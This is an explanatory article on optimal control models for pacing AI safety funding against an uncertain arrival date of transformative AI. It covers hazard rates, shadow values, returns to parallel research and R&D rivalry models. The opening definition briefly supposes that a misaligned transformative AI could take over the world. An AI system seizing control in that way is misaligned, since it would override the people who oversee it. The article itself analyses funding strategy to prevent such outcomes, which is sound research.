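# Scheduling AI safety effort against an uncertain deadline: optimal control models

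## The scheduling problem and the terms it needs

AI safety is the effort to make advanced AI systems do what people intend and to keep them from causing a catastrophe. The funders, research groups and AI companies that work on it have limited money, staff and computing power, and they have to decide how fast to use them without knowing the deadline. Optimal control models treat this decision as a mathematical problem. Optimal control is the study of how best to steer a system, such as a rocket or a national economy, over time. In these models, the quantity being controlled is safety effort, meaning the money, labour or computing power used per unit of time to make advanced AI go well.

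The deadline is the arrival of transformative AI. The philosopher Toby Ord, in *Broad Timelines* (Forethought, 2026), uses that term loosely for AI that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress and could take over the world if it were misaligned (if its goals differed from those its makers intended). It may arrive next year or in twenty years. Spending everything now makes a planner as ready as possible for next year but leaves nothing if the date turns out to be late. Saving builds a larger fund that may never be used, because the basic models give no credit for work after arrival. That is a strong assumption. Ord makes a milder claim, that this threshold matters because plans that mature after it are "likely to be significantly disrupted".

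In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (July 2014), Ord asked when an hour of work against threats to humanity's survival is worth most. He guessed that timing could change its value tenfold in either direction, with specialised research more valuable later and efforts to grow the field more valuable early. He made his argument without a mathematical model, but suggested that quantitative models might bring big gains. Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, wrote the question as a control problem in which a single funder chooses a spending rate for every year until artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people at most intellectual work) arrives.

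### The parts of a model

With most of its features switched off, Cook and Corlouer's model comes down to three lines:

dM/dt = r·M − x

dR/dt = x^η

U = ∫ p(t)·Q(R(t)) dt, with t running from 0 to infinity

The fund M and accumulated research R are state variables, stocks that the model carries forward from one moment to the next. Other models use the size of the research field or a stock of computing power as state variables. At each moment the planner chooses the control, here the spending rate x, but cannot set a stock directly. Money left in the fund grows at the interest rate r, and money spent becomes research.

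The model calculates progress at a given moment by raising effort to the power η, the returns exponent. When η is below 1, crowding work into a short period wastes some of it. Cook and Corlouer guess that η is 0.3 for research, so doubling the spending rate speeds up research by a factor of only 1.23. At that value, and ignoring interest, spending four units of money in a single year buys about 1.5 units of research, while spending one unit a year for four years buys 4. This loss from doing work in parallel instead of in sequence is called the parallelization penalty. In these models, it is the main reason not to wait until the last minute.

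Q is the success function: the probability that AI goes well, given the research that exists when it arrives. Cook and Corlouer use an S-shaped curve,

Q(R) = 1 / (1 + e^(−l·(R − R₀)))

where R₀ is the amount of research at which the odds are even and l sets how steeply they improve around that point. A planner's view of how hard the problem is goes in here. If R₀ is far away, another unit of research barely moves the odds, and the same is true once the field is well past it. Most of the gain lies in the middle.

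The last input is the forecast, given by the arrival density p(t), which is the probability per year, as estimated today, that transformative AI arrives at date t.

The third line of the model is the standard objective, U, the overall probability that AI arrives and goes well. To calculate it, we multiply the chance that AI arrives on each possible date by the chance that it goes well given the research finished by then, and add up the results. The best schedule is the one with the largest U.

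The forecast of when AI will arrive can determine which spending plan is better. In a made-up example, AI arrives in one, five or twenty years, with probabilities of 50, 30 and 20 percent. A plan that spends early has a 20, 40 or 70 percent chance of success at those dates, so its overall chance is 0.10 + 0.12 + 0.14, or 36 percent. A plan that saves first has a 10, 40 or 90 percent chance at those dates, or 35 percent overall, which is slightly worse. If the probabilities of the first and last dates are swapped, the overall chance is 51 percent for spending early and 59 percent for saving first.

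The objective takes p(t) as given, so the planner cannot change when AI arrives. Cook and Corlouer concede this, but doubt that funders could delay arrival enough to change the result much, at least if arrival is near. The objective also treats the danger from AI as a transition risk, which the world faces once, at arrival, and leaves out any state risk, which builds up for as long as the world stays as it is. It gives a success in 2080 the same weight as one in 2030. Cook and Corlouer's full version multiplies the integrand by e^(−dt), with d at 2 percent a year, mostly to allow for other catastrophes that would make the safety work pointless. A planner who cared about something other than the probability of success would need a different integrand.

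### From a forecast to a hazard rate

People usually state a forecast as a median, the date by which they think arrival is as likely as not. The models need more than a median. Survival analysis, the branch of statistics that deals with how long things last, shows how to convert a forecast into the form the models use. *Probability Models in Survival Analysis*, a chapter in an open textbook, defines the terms for light bulbs and patients, and the same definitions apply here.

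The survival probability S(t) is the chance that transformative AI has not arrived by date t. It starts at 1 and can only fall, and the arrival density p(t) is the speed at which it falls. (In Cook and Corlouer's appendix the letter S stands for something else, the funder's overall preparedness.) The hazard rate h(t) is the chance per year of arrival at t, given that it has not happened yet:

h(t) = p(t) / S(t)

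Any one of the three functions determines the other two, but p and h are easy to confuse. The density p gives the chance that the deadline falls around date t as judged today, while the hazard h gives that chance as judged by someone who has reached t without the deadline having arrived.

The simplest case is a hazard that never changes. Then S(t) = e^(−ht), and setting this equal to one half gives

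h = ln 2 / median

A median of two years means a hazard of 0.693/2, about 35 percent a year. A median of 18 years means about 4 percent. These are rates, like an interest rate under continuous compounding, so the chance of arrival within the first twelve months is lower: 29 percent for the two-year median and 3.8 percent for the 18-year one. The chance that AI will still not have arrived in ten years is 3 percent under the two-year median and 68 percent under the 18-year one.

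A constant hazard is memoryless, meaning that the expected remaining wait is the same however long the planner has already waited. This makes the algebra easy, but it fits actual forecasts badly. Ord's distribution in *Broad Timelines* has its median in 2038, twelve years off, and an 80 percent interval from 3 years to 100. A constant hazard with the same median has an 80 percent interval from just under 2 years to 40, so it puts too much probability on the next couple of years and far too little on the distant future.

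Cook and Corlouer instead use a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of the waiting time follows a bell curve. The user supplies two points (25 percent by one year, 50 percent by another) and the program fits the distribution to them. Its hazard behaves differently. It always starts at zero, rises to a maximum and then declines very slowly towards zero, as Sweet (1990) showed in *On the hazard rate of the lognormal distribution*.

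Cook and Corlouer quote an October 2022 forecast from the prediction site Metaculus that gave a 25 percent chance of AGI by 2030, 50 percent by 2040 and 75 percent by 2072. They note that different pairs of points yield different distributions. The table shows how much the distributions differ for this example, counting years from 2022.

| Years from 2022 | Constant hazard, median 18 years | Log-normal through the 25% and 50% points | Log-normal through the 50% and 75% points |
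|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.9% | 1.9% | 4.4% |
| 3 | 3.9% | 3.9% | 4.9% |
| 6 | 3.9% | 4.4% | 4.4% |
| 18 | 3.9% | 3.7% | 2.9% |
| 50 | 3.9% | 2.3% | 1.7% |

All three columns have the same median, and both log-normal columns come from the same published forecast, but the hazard one year out is more than twice as high in the last column as in the one beside it. An argument for spending now depends on near-term hazard, so a planner who specifies only a median leaves out much of what determines the schedule.

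The late decline comes from what the planner learns as years pass without AI. For example, a planner might give even odds to two worlds, a fast one with a hazard of 35 percent a year and a slow one with 4 percent. The planner's hazard starts at the average, 19.5 percent. Each year without AI is evidence for the slow world, so the planner's hazard drops to 11 percent after four years and 5 percent after ten, even though the hazard within each world stays constant.

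### The forecasts of late 2026

Forecasts have changed a lot since the Metaculus figures, much of it recently. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the "AI 2027" scenario, revises its estimates every few months. In April 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast for an AI that could replace a company's human software engineers moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 (AI Futures Project, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead reported that little had changed (*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026).

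In November, METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, estimated that the AI company Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, with perhaps 80 percent of the speed-up due to AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, translated this into a 1.7-fold acceleration attributable to AI. Three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of an acceleration that large by November below 4 percent.

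All of them now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher to arrive in 2027, roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks will arrive before 2028. If that chance is spread evenly over the nearly fourteen months from their publication date to the end of 2027, the hazard is a constant 38 to 92 percent a year, and the median arrival is nine to 22 months away. The 2022 Metaculus median for a roughly comparable event implied a hazard of 4 percent a year.

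A planner shouldn't use these numbers directly in the objective. Lifland and colleagues assume no substantial deliberate slowdown, but p(t) has to include the worlds in which governments or companies do slow down, so the right density lies somewhat later than theirs. Their methods also give different dates. Their main model, conditioned on the 1.7-fold figure, puts the median for the Superhuman AI Researcher in February 2027, while an extrapolation of how much staff say AI speeds up their work gives mid-2028.

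Other forecasters read the same evidence more cautiously. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at under 50 percent, "but not so far under". Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, objects to the step from automated AI research to superintelligence. He argues that METR's findings concern only the first, and that people with long timelines mostly doubt it would lead quickly to superhuman ability in other fields, where data may be slow to collect. That seems right about what METR measured, and it weakens the 35 to 65 percent figure far more than the forecast of a Superhuman AI Researcher. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), a July interview with Rob Wiblin, Ord calls transformative AI likely a decade away, though he was speaking before METR's report.

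Some evidence suggests that forecasters tend to underestimate AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored predictions against 18 months of progress and found that nearly everyone had expected less than happened. Superforecasters (people with the best records on geopolitical questions) underestimated progress the most, while the leaders of AI companies were a little too optimistic. The general underestimate is a reason to shift p(t) earlier, but one 18-month period isn't enough to determine by how much.

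Part of the disagreement is about what counts as arrival. Mowshowitz distinguishes between the date when a capability exists, the date when it changes the physical world, and the point of no return, after which human decisions no longer alter the outcome. The standard objective depends on the date when further safety work stops mattering, which is closest to the point of no return. A Superhuman AI Researcher might arrive months or years before that date. Nobody publishes a full probability density for when safety work stops mattering, so modellers use one for a related event.

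### Shadow values, Pontryagin's principle and Bellman's equation

A schedule assigns a spending rate to every moment, so the planner faces infinitely many choices, and each affects all the later ones. In the 1950s the Soviet mathematician Lev Pontryagin and his colleagues found a way to break such a problem into separate choices, one per moment, by assigning each stock a value per unit.

That price is the shadow value, or costate: how much one more unit of the stock at date t would add to the final goal. In the three-line model there is a shadow value for money, v_M, and one for research, v_R, and both are in units of probability of success. Once the planner has them, the choice at each moment is a comparison. A dollar can stay in the fund, where it is worth v_M, or buy research. Pontryagin's principle tells the planner to spend until the last unit is worth the same in every use:

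η·x^(η−1)·v_R = v_M

The left side is the research that the last dollar buys, times what that research is worth. The right side is what the dollar is worth unspent. Cook and Corlouer's full model adds a second use for money, influence over AI developers, so the same rule equalises three values instead of two. If η equals 1, x drops out of the equation and the planner generally cannot balance the two sides. The optimum is then at an extreme, such as spending everything at one date, which is called a corner solution.

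The shadow values have readable meanings of their own. For research, in the three-line model,

v_R(t) = ∫ p(s)·Q′(R(s)) ds, with s running from t to infinity

where Q′ is the amount by which one more unit of research raises the odds of success. An extra unit today helps in every world where AI arrives later than today, in proportion to how likely that world is and how steep the success curve is by then. As possible arrival dates go by, there are fewer worlds left to help, and v_R falls. The value of money falls too, at the interest rate r, because a dollar held early has longer to grow. Spending rises over time while v_M is falling faster than v_R, and declines when v_R is falling faster. With η at 0.3, a doubling of v_R relative to v_M multiplies the best spending rate by about 2.7.

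The shadow values depend on the future schedule, which in turn depends on them. The planner knows the stocks at the start, but the natural conditions on the shadow values apply at the end, when more research can no longer help. Cook and Corlouer solve this problem numerically. Their printed equations for how the shadow values change lack a minus sign that the principle requires. Even a schedule that satisfies every condition may not be the best one. With an S-shaped success function, rushing to the steep part of the curve now and saving for a long time before a later attempt can both satisfy the conditions, and Cook and Corlouer warn that their program does not always find the global optimum.

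The American mathematician Richard Bellman took another route in the same decade. Let V(M, R, t) be the best probability of success still achievable by a planner who reaches date t with fund M, research R and no AI yet. Over a short interval dt, one of two things happens. AI arrives, with probability h(t)·dt, and the planner gets Q(R). Or it doesn't, and the planner carries on with slightly different stocks. Bellman's equation says that V is the average of these two outcomes, weighted by their probabilities, under the best choice of spending:

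V(M, R, t) = max over x of { h(t)·dt·Q(R) + (1 − h(t)·dt)·V(M + dM, R + dR, t + dt) }

The forecast enters this equation as a hazard rate because the equation applies only while the deadline has not yet arrived. If the hazard rate is constant, V depends on the stocks but not on the date, which is a large part of that assumption's appeal.

Pontryagin's method traces one path from one starting point. Bellman's method gives the best spending rate for every combination of stocks the planner might hold, so it still works after a surprise, such as a large new donation or a failed research programme, but it takes more computation. With a hundred possible levels for each stock, two stocks give ten thousand combinations at every date, and three give a million. Where both methods apply, they give the same shadow value for a stock, which is the slope of V with respect to that stock times the survival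 probability S(t).

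## A fixed fund and a random deadline: the simplest model

Suppose a funder has a fixed sum of money, earns interest on it, and wants as much safety research as possible to exist on the day transformative AI arrives. This is about the smallest model that gives usable advice on timing, and pen and paper are enough to solve it. The derivation below is original rather than a summary of a published one, and so are the numerical examples. The equations for money and research are those of Cook and Corlouer's stripped-down system, with u for the spending rate:

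dM/dt = r·M − u

dR/dt = u^η

J = ∫ p(t)·R(t) dt, with t running from 0 to infinity

The objective J is the expected amount of research available when AI arrives. Unlike the S-shaped success function, J has no ceiling, so the thousandth unit of research counts as much as the first. This simplifies the algebra but causes problems when AI is likely to be far away.

### How spending should change over time

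Because p(t) is the speed at which S(t) falls, integration by parts turns the goal into

J = R(0) + ∫ S(t)·u(t)^η dt

as long as S(t)·R(t) shrinks to zero in the long run. The original form adds up research on the day AI arrives. The new form credits each piece of research on the day the funder pays for it, at a discount. Work done in year five is useful only if AI hasn't arrived by then, so it counts at S(5). The research that exists at the start, R(0), is in hand whatever happens and has no effect on the schedule.

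Next comes the budget. A dollar spent at date t uses up only e^(−rt) dollars of today's fund, because the money earns interest in the meantime. A funder who plans to use the whole fund therefore has

∫ e^(−rt)·u(t) dt = M₀

where M₀ is the fund at the start.

The last dollar spent at date t buys η·u^(η−1) units of research, which count at S(t). On the best schedule, a dollar taken from today's fund must add the same amount to the goal whichever date it goes to, since otherwise the funder could gain by moving money from one date to another. So at every date

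S(t)·η·u(t)^(η−1) = μ·e^(−rt)

where μ is a single number, the expected research that one more dollar today would add. This is Pontryagin's condition again. With J as the goal, the shadow value of research is simply S(t), and the shadow value of money falls at the interest rate. Solving for u gives

u(t) = C·[S(t)·e^(rt)]^(1/(1−η))

with the constant C set so that the schedule uses up the fund. The expression in square brackets is what a dollar saved until date t is worth on average: it has grown to e^(rt), and the chance that it is still in time is S(t). Taking logarithms and differentiating gives the growth rate of spending:

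(1/u)·du/dt = (r − h(t)) / (1 − η)

The numerator is the difference between two effects of waiting: saved money grows at the interest rate r, but the chance to use it disappears at the hazard rate h. The denominator determines how strongly spending responds to that difference. If interest exceeds the hazard by two percentage points, spending should grow by about 3 percent a year when η is 0.3 and by 20 percent a year when η is 0.9.

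Only one schedule satisfies this condition and uses up the fund, and it is the best one. Returns diminish at each date and don't depend on spending at other dates, so there are no false optima where a solver can get stuck, as there can be with an S-shaped success function.

### The shapes a schedule can take

If the hazard is above the interest rate at every date, spending is highest on the first day and falls from then on, because money loses usefulness faster than it earns interest. The funder still holds some money back, but only to avoid crowding too much research into the first months.

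If the hazard starts below the interest rate and rises past it, spending grows until the two are equal and then falls. At first AI is unlikely to arrive soon, so saved money gains more from interest than it loses, on average, from the chance that AI arrives before the money is spent.

Other forecasts produce different spending paths. If the hazard is constant and a little below the interest rate, spending rises forever. A funder who gives even odds to the fast and slow worlds of the earlier example has a hazard that falls over time. At 8.5 percent interest and η of 0.3, that funder's spending drops by about a third over the first six years and then starts to climb. The funder spends more at first in case the fast world is the real one. By year six the fast world has become unlikely, so it makes sense to save for the slow one.

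When η equals 1, returns don't diminish as the funder spends more at once. Each dollar invested today and spent at date t adds S(t)·e^(rt) to the goal, so the best plan is a corner solution: spend everything at the date when S(t)·e^(rt) is largest. If the hazard is always above the interest rate, that date is today. If the hazard starts below the interest rate and rises past it once, the best date is when the two are equal. In both cases, spending peaks at the same date for every η below 1, and η changes only how tightly spending clusters around it.

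A made-up example shows how quickly the best plan shifts from spending everything at once to spreading it out as η falls below 1. Interest is 10 percent, and the hazard starts at zero and rises by two percentage points a year, so the two are equal in year five. A dollar saved until then is worth 28 percent more, on average, than a dollar today. For η below 1, u(t) is a bell curve centred on year five and cut off at year zero, with a standard deviation of √((1 − η)/0.02) years.

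| η | Spending today, as a yearly share of the fund | Spending today, relative to the peak | When spending is above half its peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | One instant, at year 5 |
| 0.9 | 2.4% | 8% | Years 2.4 to 7.6 |
| 0.5 | 10% | 61% | The start to year 10.9 |
| 0.3 | 11% | 70% | The start to year 12 |

Lowering η from 1 to 0.9 turns a single payment into a programme of several years. At 0.5 the peak has almost gone, and the funder spends at a fairly even rate for a decade. If the true value is 0.5, a funder who assumes it is 1 and spends the whole fund in the twelve months around year five gets about a third of the expected research that the best schedule would produce.

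### What share of the fund to spend each year

With a constant hazard, spending changes at a constant rate g = (r − h)/(1 − η), and the whole schedule costs u(0)/(r − g) in today's money. Setting this equal to M₀ and substituting for g gives the share of the fund to spend per year:

u/M = (h − η·r) / (1 − η)

Because a constant hazard is memoryless, the share is the same at every date.

With a hazard of 10 percent, interest of 5 percent and η of 0.5, the share of the fund spent each year is (0.10 − 0.025)/0.5, or 15 percent. Since the fund earns only 5 percent, both the fund and the spending shrink by 10 percent a year.

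Cook and Corlouer assume that money for AI safety will grow at 8.5 percent a year in the long run, roughly the historical return on the American stock market. With that return and their η of 0.3, the funder spends about 46 percent of the fund per year if the median arrival is two years away, and about 2 percent if it is 18 years away. The 46 percent is a continuous rate applied to a shrinking fund, so the funder spends about 38 percent of the starting sum in the first twelve months. With the 18-year median, the fund earns much more than it pays out, and spending grows by 6.6 percent a year.

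The 18-year case uses the median Metaculus forecast from 2022. By April 2026 the median had moved to 2032, according to *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026). A constant hazard with a six-year median gives an annual spending share of 13 percent of the fund. The AI Futures Project's November 2026 forecast implies a hazard of 38 to 92 percent a year, and therefore spending at a rate of 51 to 128 percent a year. The fund would halve in 20 months at the low end of that range and in seven months at the high end.

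Small errors in the share lose little of the expected research. A funder who spends x times the best share gets x^η/(1 − η + η·x) of the maximum. At η of 0.3, spending half the best share loses 4 percent and spending twice the best share loses 5 percent. But a funder who plans for an 18-year median when the true median is two years loses 46 percent, and one who plans for two years when the true median is 18 loses 68 percent. Spending too fast is the worse mistake in this model because it both crowds the research and gives up years of interest. Part of the difference comes from the goal, though, which gives unlimited credit for the very large stocks of research that a patient funder builds up if AI comes late.

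### When waiting always pays

The formula breaks down when the hazard is at or below η·r, because the share falls to zero or turns negative. If a funder postpones an entire schedule by a year, the extra interest makes every payment e^r times as large, so each payment buys e^(η·r) times as much research, but the chance of being in time is multiplied by e^(−h). When η·r is larger than h, each additional year of delay improves the result, so there is no best schedule, and a funder who keeps postponing never spends anything. When h equals η·r, postponing makes no difference, but spreading the money over a longer time always helps, so there is still no best schedule.

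With 8.5 percent interest and η at 0.3, this happens once the median is more than 27 years away. With η at 0.5 the limit is 16 years, so even the 18-year median has no solution. If a funder in that position waits 200 years, the chance that AI still hasn't arrived is about one in 2,200, but the fund will have grown 24-million-fold, which with η at 0.5 buys 4,900 times as much research. On average, waiting therefore gives more than twice the result of starting the same plan today. That average depends entirely on an outcome that almost certainly won't happen and a fund far larger than any real one could become.

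This problem arises because the objective has no upper limit, so a tiny probability can outweigh everything else if the payoff attached to it grows fast enough. A log-normal hazard always eventually falls below η·r, so no log-normal forecast has a best schedule under this objective. A success function that can't exceed 1 removes the problem, because past some point more research adds almost nothing and waiting for it is pointless.

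Discounting can help too. Cook and Corlouer discount by 2 percent a year for other catastrophes, which has the same effect as adding 2 percentage points to a constant hazard. This raises the share for an 18-year median from 1.9 to 4.7 percent, a large effect for a number funders can only guess at. It wouldn't solve the problem with a log-normal forecast, however, because 2 percent is still below η·r, which is 2.55 percent on their figures.

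### Why doubling the effort doesn't double the progress

Spending should be spread out because of the parallelization penalty, so the justification for the schedule depends on η being below 1. There is a strong case for this in principle. *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell 2026) starts by contrasting research with ordinary production. Twice the labour and machinery can always make at least twice as many chairs, because a second factory can copy the first. But two research teams that do the same work produce only one discovery, since a second copy of a paper is worth almost nothing. Teams often can't tell in advance that they are duplicating each other's work, particularly when they start at the same time.

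Some steps also have to be done in sequence. Trammell gives the example of trying to double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes. No number of engineers could do it, because they must identify, install and test one improvement before starting on the next. Ord made a similar argument about safety research in his 2014 essay for the Global Priorities Project, comparing it to a skyscraper whose builders must finish one storey before starting the next. He called this the factor he was least certain of, and noted that examples from business suggest sequences of a couple of years at most. If that holds for safety research, the penalty is a good reason not to leave everything to the last few months, but it gives little reason to start decades ahead.

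Moving fast is also less efficient because newcomers need training, usually from the people who are already most productive. Cook and Corlouer point out that the amount of background a newcomer must learn grows as the field advances. A funder who doubles a budget in a year also won't find twice as many good researchers to hire, so the exponent for money, which is what u represents in the model, should be lower than the exponent for labour.

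One exponent can't represent all of this accurately. When spending is very small, u^η gives enormous returns to the first dollar, so the model has the funder spending something at every date. When spending is very large, it lets research go arbitrarily fast. Trammell considers that implausible and argues that today's tools limit how much effort a field can absorb at once. Such a limit would matter little to a funder who spreads money over a decade, but a great deal to one who follows the formula with a hazard of 92 percent a year.

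### Estimates of the exponent

Economists have studied the same quantity in research generally. Their standard equation for technological progress, which goes back to work by Charles Jones in 1995, is

dA/dt = δ·E^λ·A^(1−β)

where A is the level of technology, E is research effort, δ is a constant and β describes how much harder ideas become to find as technology advances. The exponent λ plays the part of η. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, calls it the stepping-on-toes parameter, because researchers who work side by side get in each other's way.

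λ is hard to measure because it and β have similar effects on the historical record. If research effort doubles and progress speeds up by only a fifth, the cause might be duplicated work, or researchers might have used up the easy ideas. Tadepalli's method can estimate λ only in combination with other parameters. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) likewise estimates a combined return to research, dividing the growth of algorithmic efficiency by the growth of research effort. The combined estimate is enough for studying whether AI progress will accelerate by itself, but a funder choosing a schedule needs λ separately. Spacing work out reduces duplication, but it doesn't stop ideas from getting harder to find, because that depends on how much research people have already done and not on how fast they did it.

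Existing estimates vary widely. Sequeira and Neves (2020), in *Stepping on toes in the production of knowledge*, pooled the economic literature and found an average exponent of about 0.2, which means that doubling the resources speeds up discovery by only 15 percent. They also found some publication bias. Estimates were higher in studies that measured research inputs as labour and in studies that used instrumental variables, a technique for separating cause from correlation. Both results suggest that the exponent for labour is somewhat above 0.2.

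*GATE* (2025), a model of AI and the economy from the research group Epoch AI, uses about 0.4 for labour and multiplies this by 0.35 to convert it to a value for money, 0.14. The 0.4 comes from data on Stockfish, an open-source chess engine with unusually good records of the effort behind each improvement. Those data are from *Estimating Idea Production* (2024), which found only weak evidence, even for chess, that more research input caused faster progress. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses a higher value, 0.75, for the economy as a whole, but acknowledges that the parameter is hard to separate from diminishing returns to technology itself. Cook and Corlouer's 0.3 is a guess by Cook, who reports spending "at least five minutes" on each parameter and sometimes no more. His 90 percent interval runs from 0.1 to 0.6.

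The exponent η may also fall as a field grows. *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, a forum post about AI companies, assumes an exponent of roughly 0.7 for an expansion from 800 to 4,000 employees and 0.3 for one from 4,000 to 200,000. The fivefold expansion would then speed up research by a factor of 3.1, and the fiftyfold one by only 3.2. These exponents are assumptions rather than measurements, but a decline is plausible because a growing field can hand out the easily divided tasks first.

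AI systems now do a growing share of research, so the exponent for groups of AI agents matters too. Trammell expects agents to be easier to coordinate than people, because new copies start with the same knowledge and can share code and logs without training. But copies of one model also have the same blind spots. He suggests giving increasingly large groups of agents one well-defined problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and measuring how much they achieve in a fixed time. He says researchers have barely studied the question.

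A few recent experiments come close to that design. In *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* (2026), running four agents in parallel instead of one helped on three of four tasks. It raised the average best score on a programming-contest problem by 21 percent, but did not help on the task closest to Trammell's proposal, improving the training of a small language model. *AgentRxiv* (2025) compared three automated laboratories running in parallel to a single laboratory working sequentially. The three wrote 120 papers and reached 79.8 percent accuracy on their benchmark, while the single laboratory wrote 40 and reached 78.2 percent. The parallel group hit its milestones sooner, but with much duplicated work.

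Neither experiment yields a value for η, because a benchmark score isn't a unit of research, and a score near its maximum will show small gains however good the extra work is. *AIRA_2* (2026) also fits a formula for performance as a function of the number of agents and the running time. The formula fits the data closely, but it assumes diminishing returns to both, so the fit isn't independent evidence for them. The formula also differs from the control model, in which twice the time at the same effort always gives twice the research. On a benchmark, the top score limits what extra time can add.

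How much this uncertainty matters depends on the forecast. The table gives the share of the fund to spend each year at 8.5 percent interest.

| η | Median 2 years away | Median 6 years away | Median 18 years away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.14 (*GATE*, for money) | 39% | 12% | 3.1% |
| 0.2 (Sequeira and Neves, average) | 41% | 12% | 2.7% |
| 0.3 (Cook and Corlouer) | 46% | 13% | 1.9% |
| 0.5 | 61% | 15% | No best schedule |
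| 0.75 (*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*) | 113% | 21% | No best schedule |

A higher η raises the share when the hazard is above the interest rate and lowers it when the hazard is below. This is because less is lost by concentrating work in time when η is higher, so the funder shifts more spending towards the best date, whether that is now or much later. As η approaches zero, the share approaches the hazard rate. For a median of six years, any η from 0.14 to 0.5 gives a share between 12 and 15 percent, so a funder with that forecast could settle the spending rate without knowing η precisely. Moving the median from six years to two changes the share far more than the dispute over stepping on toes does.

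## Research projects facing unknown rivals: the economists' models

Economists solved a closely related problem decades earlier, for a company that wants to finish a research project and collect a prize, such as a patent. *Optimal Funding Paths for a Class of Risky R&D Projects* traces the optimal control version back to a 1962 paper by S. W. Hess. The company's best plan usually differs a lot from a safety funder's. The company's spending starts low and rises until the project ends, and the threat of losing to a rival makes it rise faster, whereas a higher hazard has the opposite effect in the safety model.

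### A project with a known finishing line

Lucas (1971), in *Optimal Management of a Research and Development Project*, set out four models of a single project that costs money until it is complete and then pays a return. The completion date is either known or random, and the yearly cost is either fixed or chosen by the manager, who can spend more to finish sooner. Grossman and Shapiro (1985), in *Optimal Dynamic R&D Programs*, extended the deterministic version in which the manager controls spending and knows how much progress the project needs. Its state variable is the progress made so far, and its control is the spending rate.

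As in the safety model, haste costs extra. One reason arises in projects with many possible approaches, each with a low chance of working, which Scherer (1966) studied in *Time-Cost Tradeoffs in Uncertain Empirical Research Projects*. Suppose an approach takes a year, costs $1 million and works one time in five. Trying approaches one after another takes five years and $5 million on average. Trying five at a time takes an average of 1.5 years and $7.4 million, because the company pays for some approaches that an earlier success would have made unnecessary. Spending five times as fast makes the project 3.4 times as fast, which corresponds to a returns exponent η of about 0.75.

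Grossman and Shapiro allow for any form of diminishing returns. The worked case that follows is original and uses the same power law as the safety model. A project needs L units of progress, spending at rate u produces u^η units a year, and a prize W arrives at the finishing date T. The company maximises

W·e^(−rT) − ∫ e^(−rt)·u(t) dt, with t running from 0 to T

subject to

∫ u(t)^η dt = L

A unit of progress is equally useful whenever the company makes it, since the prize comes only when all L units are done. Its cost does depend on the date. One more unit at date t costs u^(1−η)/η dollars, and discounting multiplies that by e^(−rt). On the cheapest schedule the discounted cost of one more unit is the same at every date, so u^(1−η) has to grow at the rate r, and spending grows at

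(1/u)·du/dt = r / (1 − η)

With interest at 5 percent and η at 0.5, spending rises by 10 percent a year. Discounting is the only reason for the increase. Grossman and Shapiro note that the company would spend at a constant rate if the interest rate were zero.

The company also chooses when to finish. Finishing slightly sooner brings the prize forward but means spending more to do the last of the work faster. The gain and the extra spending balance when the final spending rate is η·r·W/(1 − η), which doesn't depend on L. A harder project therefore ends at the same spending rate as an easy one, but starts at a lower rate.

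Now suppose a rival may finish first, with a constant hazard h, and that the company then gets nothing and stops work. It collects the prize only if no rival has appeared by T, and pays the bill for date t only if no rival has appeared by t. Both the prize and the bills pick up a factor of e^(−ht), so r + h replaces r everywhere, and spending grows at

(1/u)·du/dt = (r + h) / (1 − η)

The table compares the two cases for a made-up project with a prize of $100 million, an interest rate of 5 percent and η of 0.5. The project needs 20 units of progress, which would take twenty years at a steady $1 million a year.

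| | No rival | Rival with a hazard of 10% a year |
|---|---|---|
| Spending rate at the start | $1.5 million a year | $0.8 million a year |
| Growth of spending | 10% a year | 30% a year |
| Spending rate at the end | $5 million a year | $15 million a year |
| Time to finish | 11.9 years | 9.9 years |
| Value of the project at the start | $30.6 million | $5.1 million |

The threatened company starts at half the rate and still plans to finish two years earlier. It delays spending because there is a good chance that it will never have to pay, then speeds up at the end, when the prize is close and a rival could still take it. If the rival's hazard were 20 percent or more, the project wouldn't be worth starting.

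Kamien and Schwartz had studied such threats since the early 1970s. *Timing of innovations under rivalry* (1972) models a company that chooses how fast to develop. The company knows what it would cost to finish by any given date, and is uncertain only about when a rival will finish. *Risky R & D with Rivalry* (1974) combines this with their 1971 model, in which the company doesn't know how much work its own project needs. If we rule out success before the last unit of progress, their general condition for the best path gives the same growth rate as above.

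Kamien and Schwartz also compared two companies that are identical except that one expects rivals. When plotted against progress, the two spending paths cross at most once. If they cross, the company expecting rivals spends less before the crossing and more after it. Kamien and Schwartz couldn't establish whether the paths must cross. In the worked example, that depends on the length of the project. The paths cross when 16.4 units of progress remain, so in a shorter project the company expecting rivals spends more from the first day.

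### When nobody knows how much work is needed

In the 1971 model and in much of Grossman and Shapiro's paper, the company doesn't know how much progress it needs to finish the project. The state variable is still accumulated progress and the control is still spending, but success may come at any point. The important quantity is the completion rate, which is the chance per unit of progress that the next bit of work finishes the project, given that the work so far hasn't.

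Grossman and Shapiro solved this version with Bellman's equation and found that spending depends only on what the project is currently worth. With the power law and no rival, the rule is

u = η·r·V / (1 − η)

where V is the expected value of carrying on. At 5 percent interest and η of 0.5, the company spends 5 percent of the project's current value per year. Good news raises spending and bad news lowers it.

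If the completion rate never falls as work accumulates, each failure makes the company more confident that success is near, so V rises and spending rises with it. Kamien and Schwartz proved this for a single company in 1971, and their later paper extended it to a company with rivals. If the completion rate falls for a while, spending may drop and recover, or the company may give up. If the completion rate is constant, the company learns nothing from failure and spends at a constant rate.

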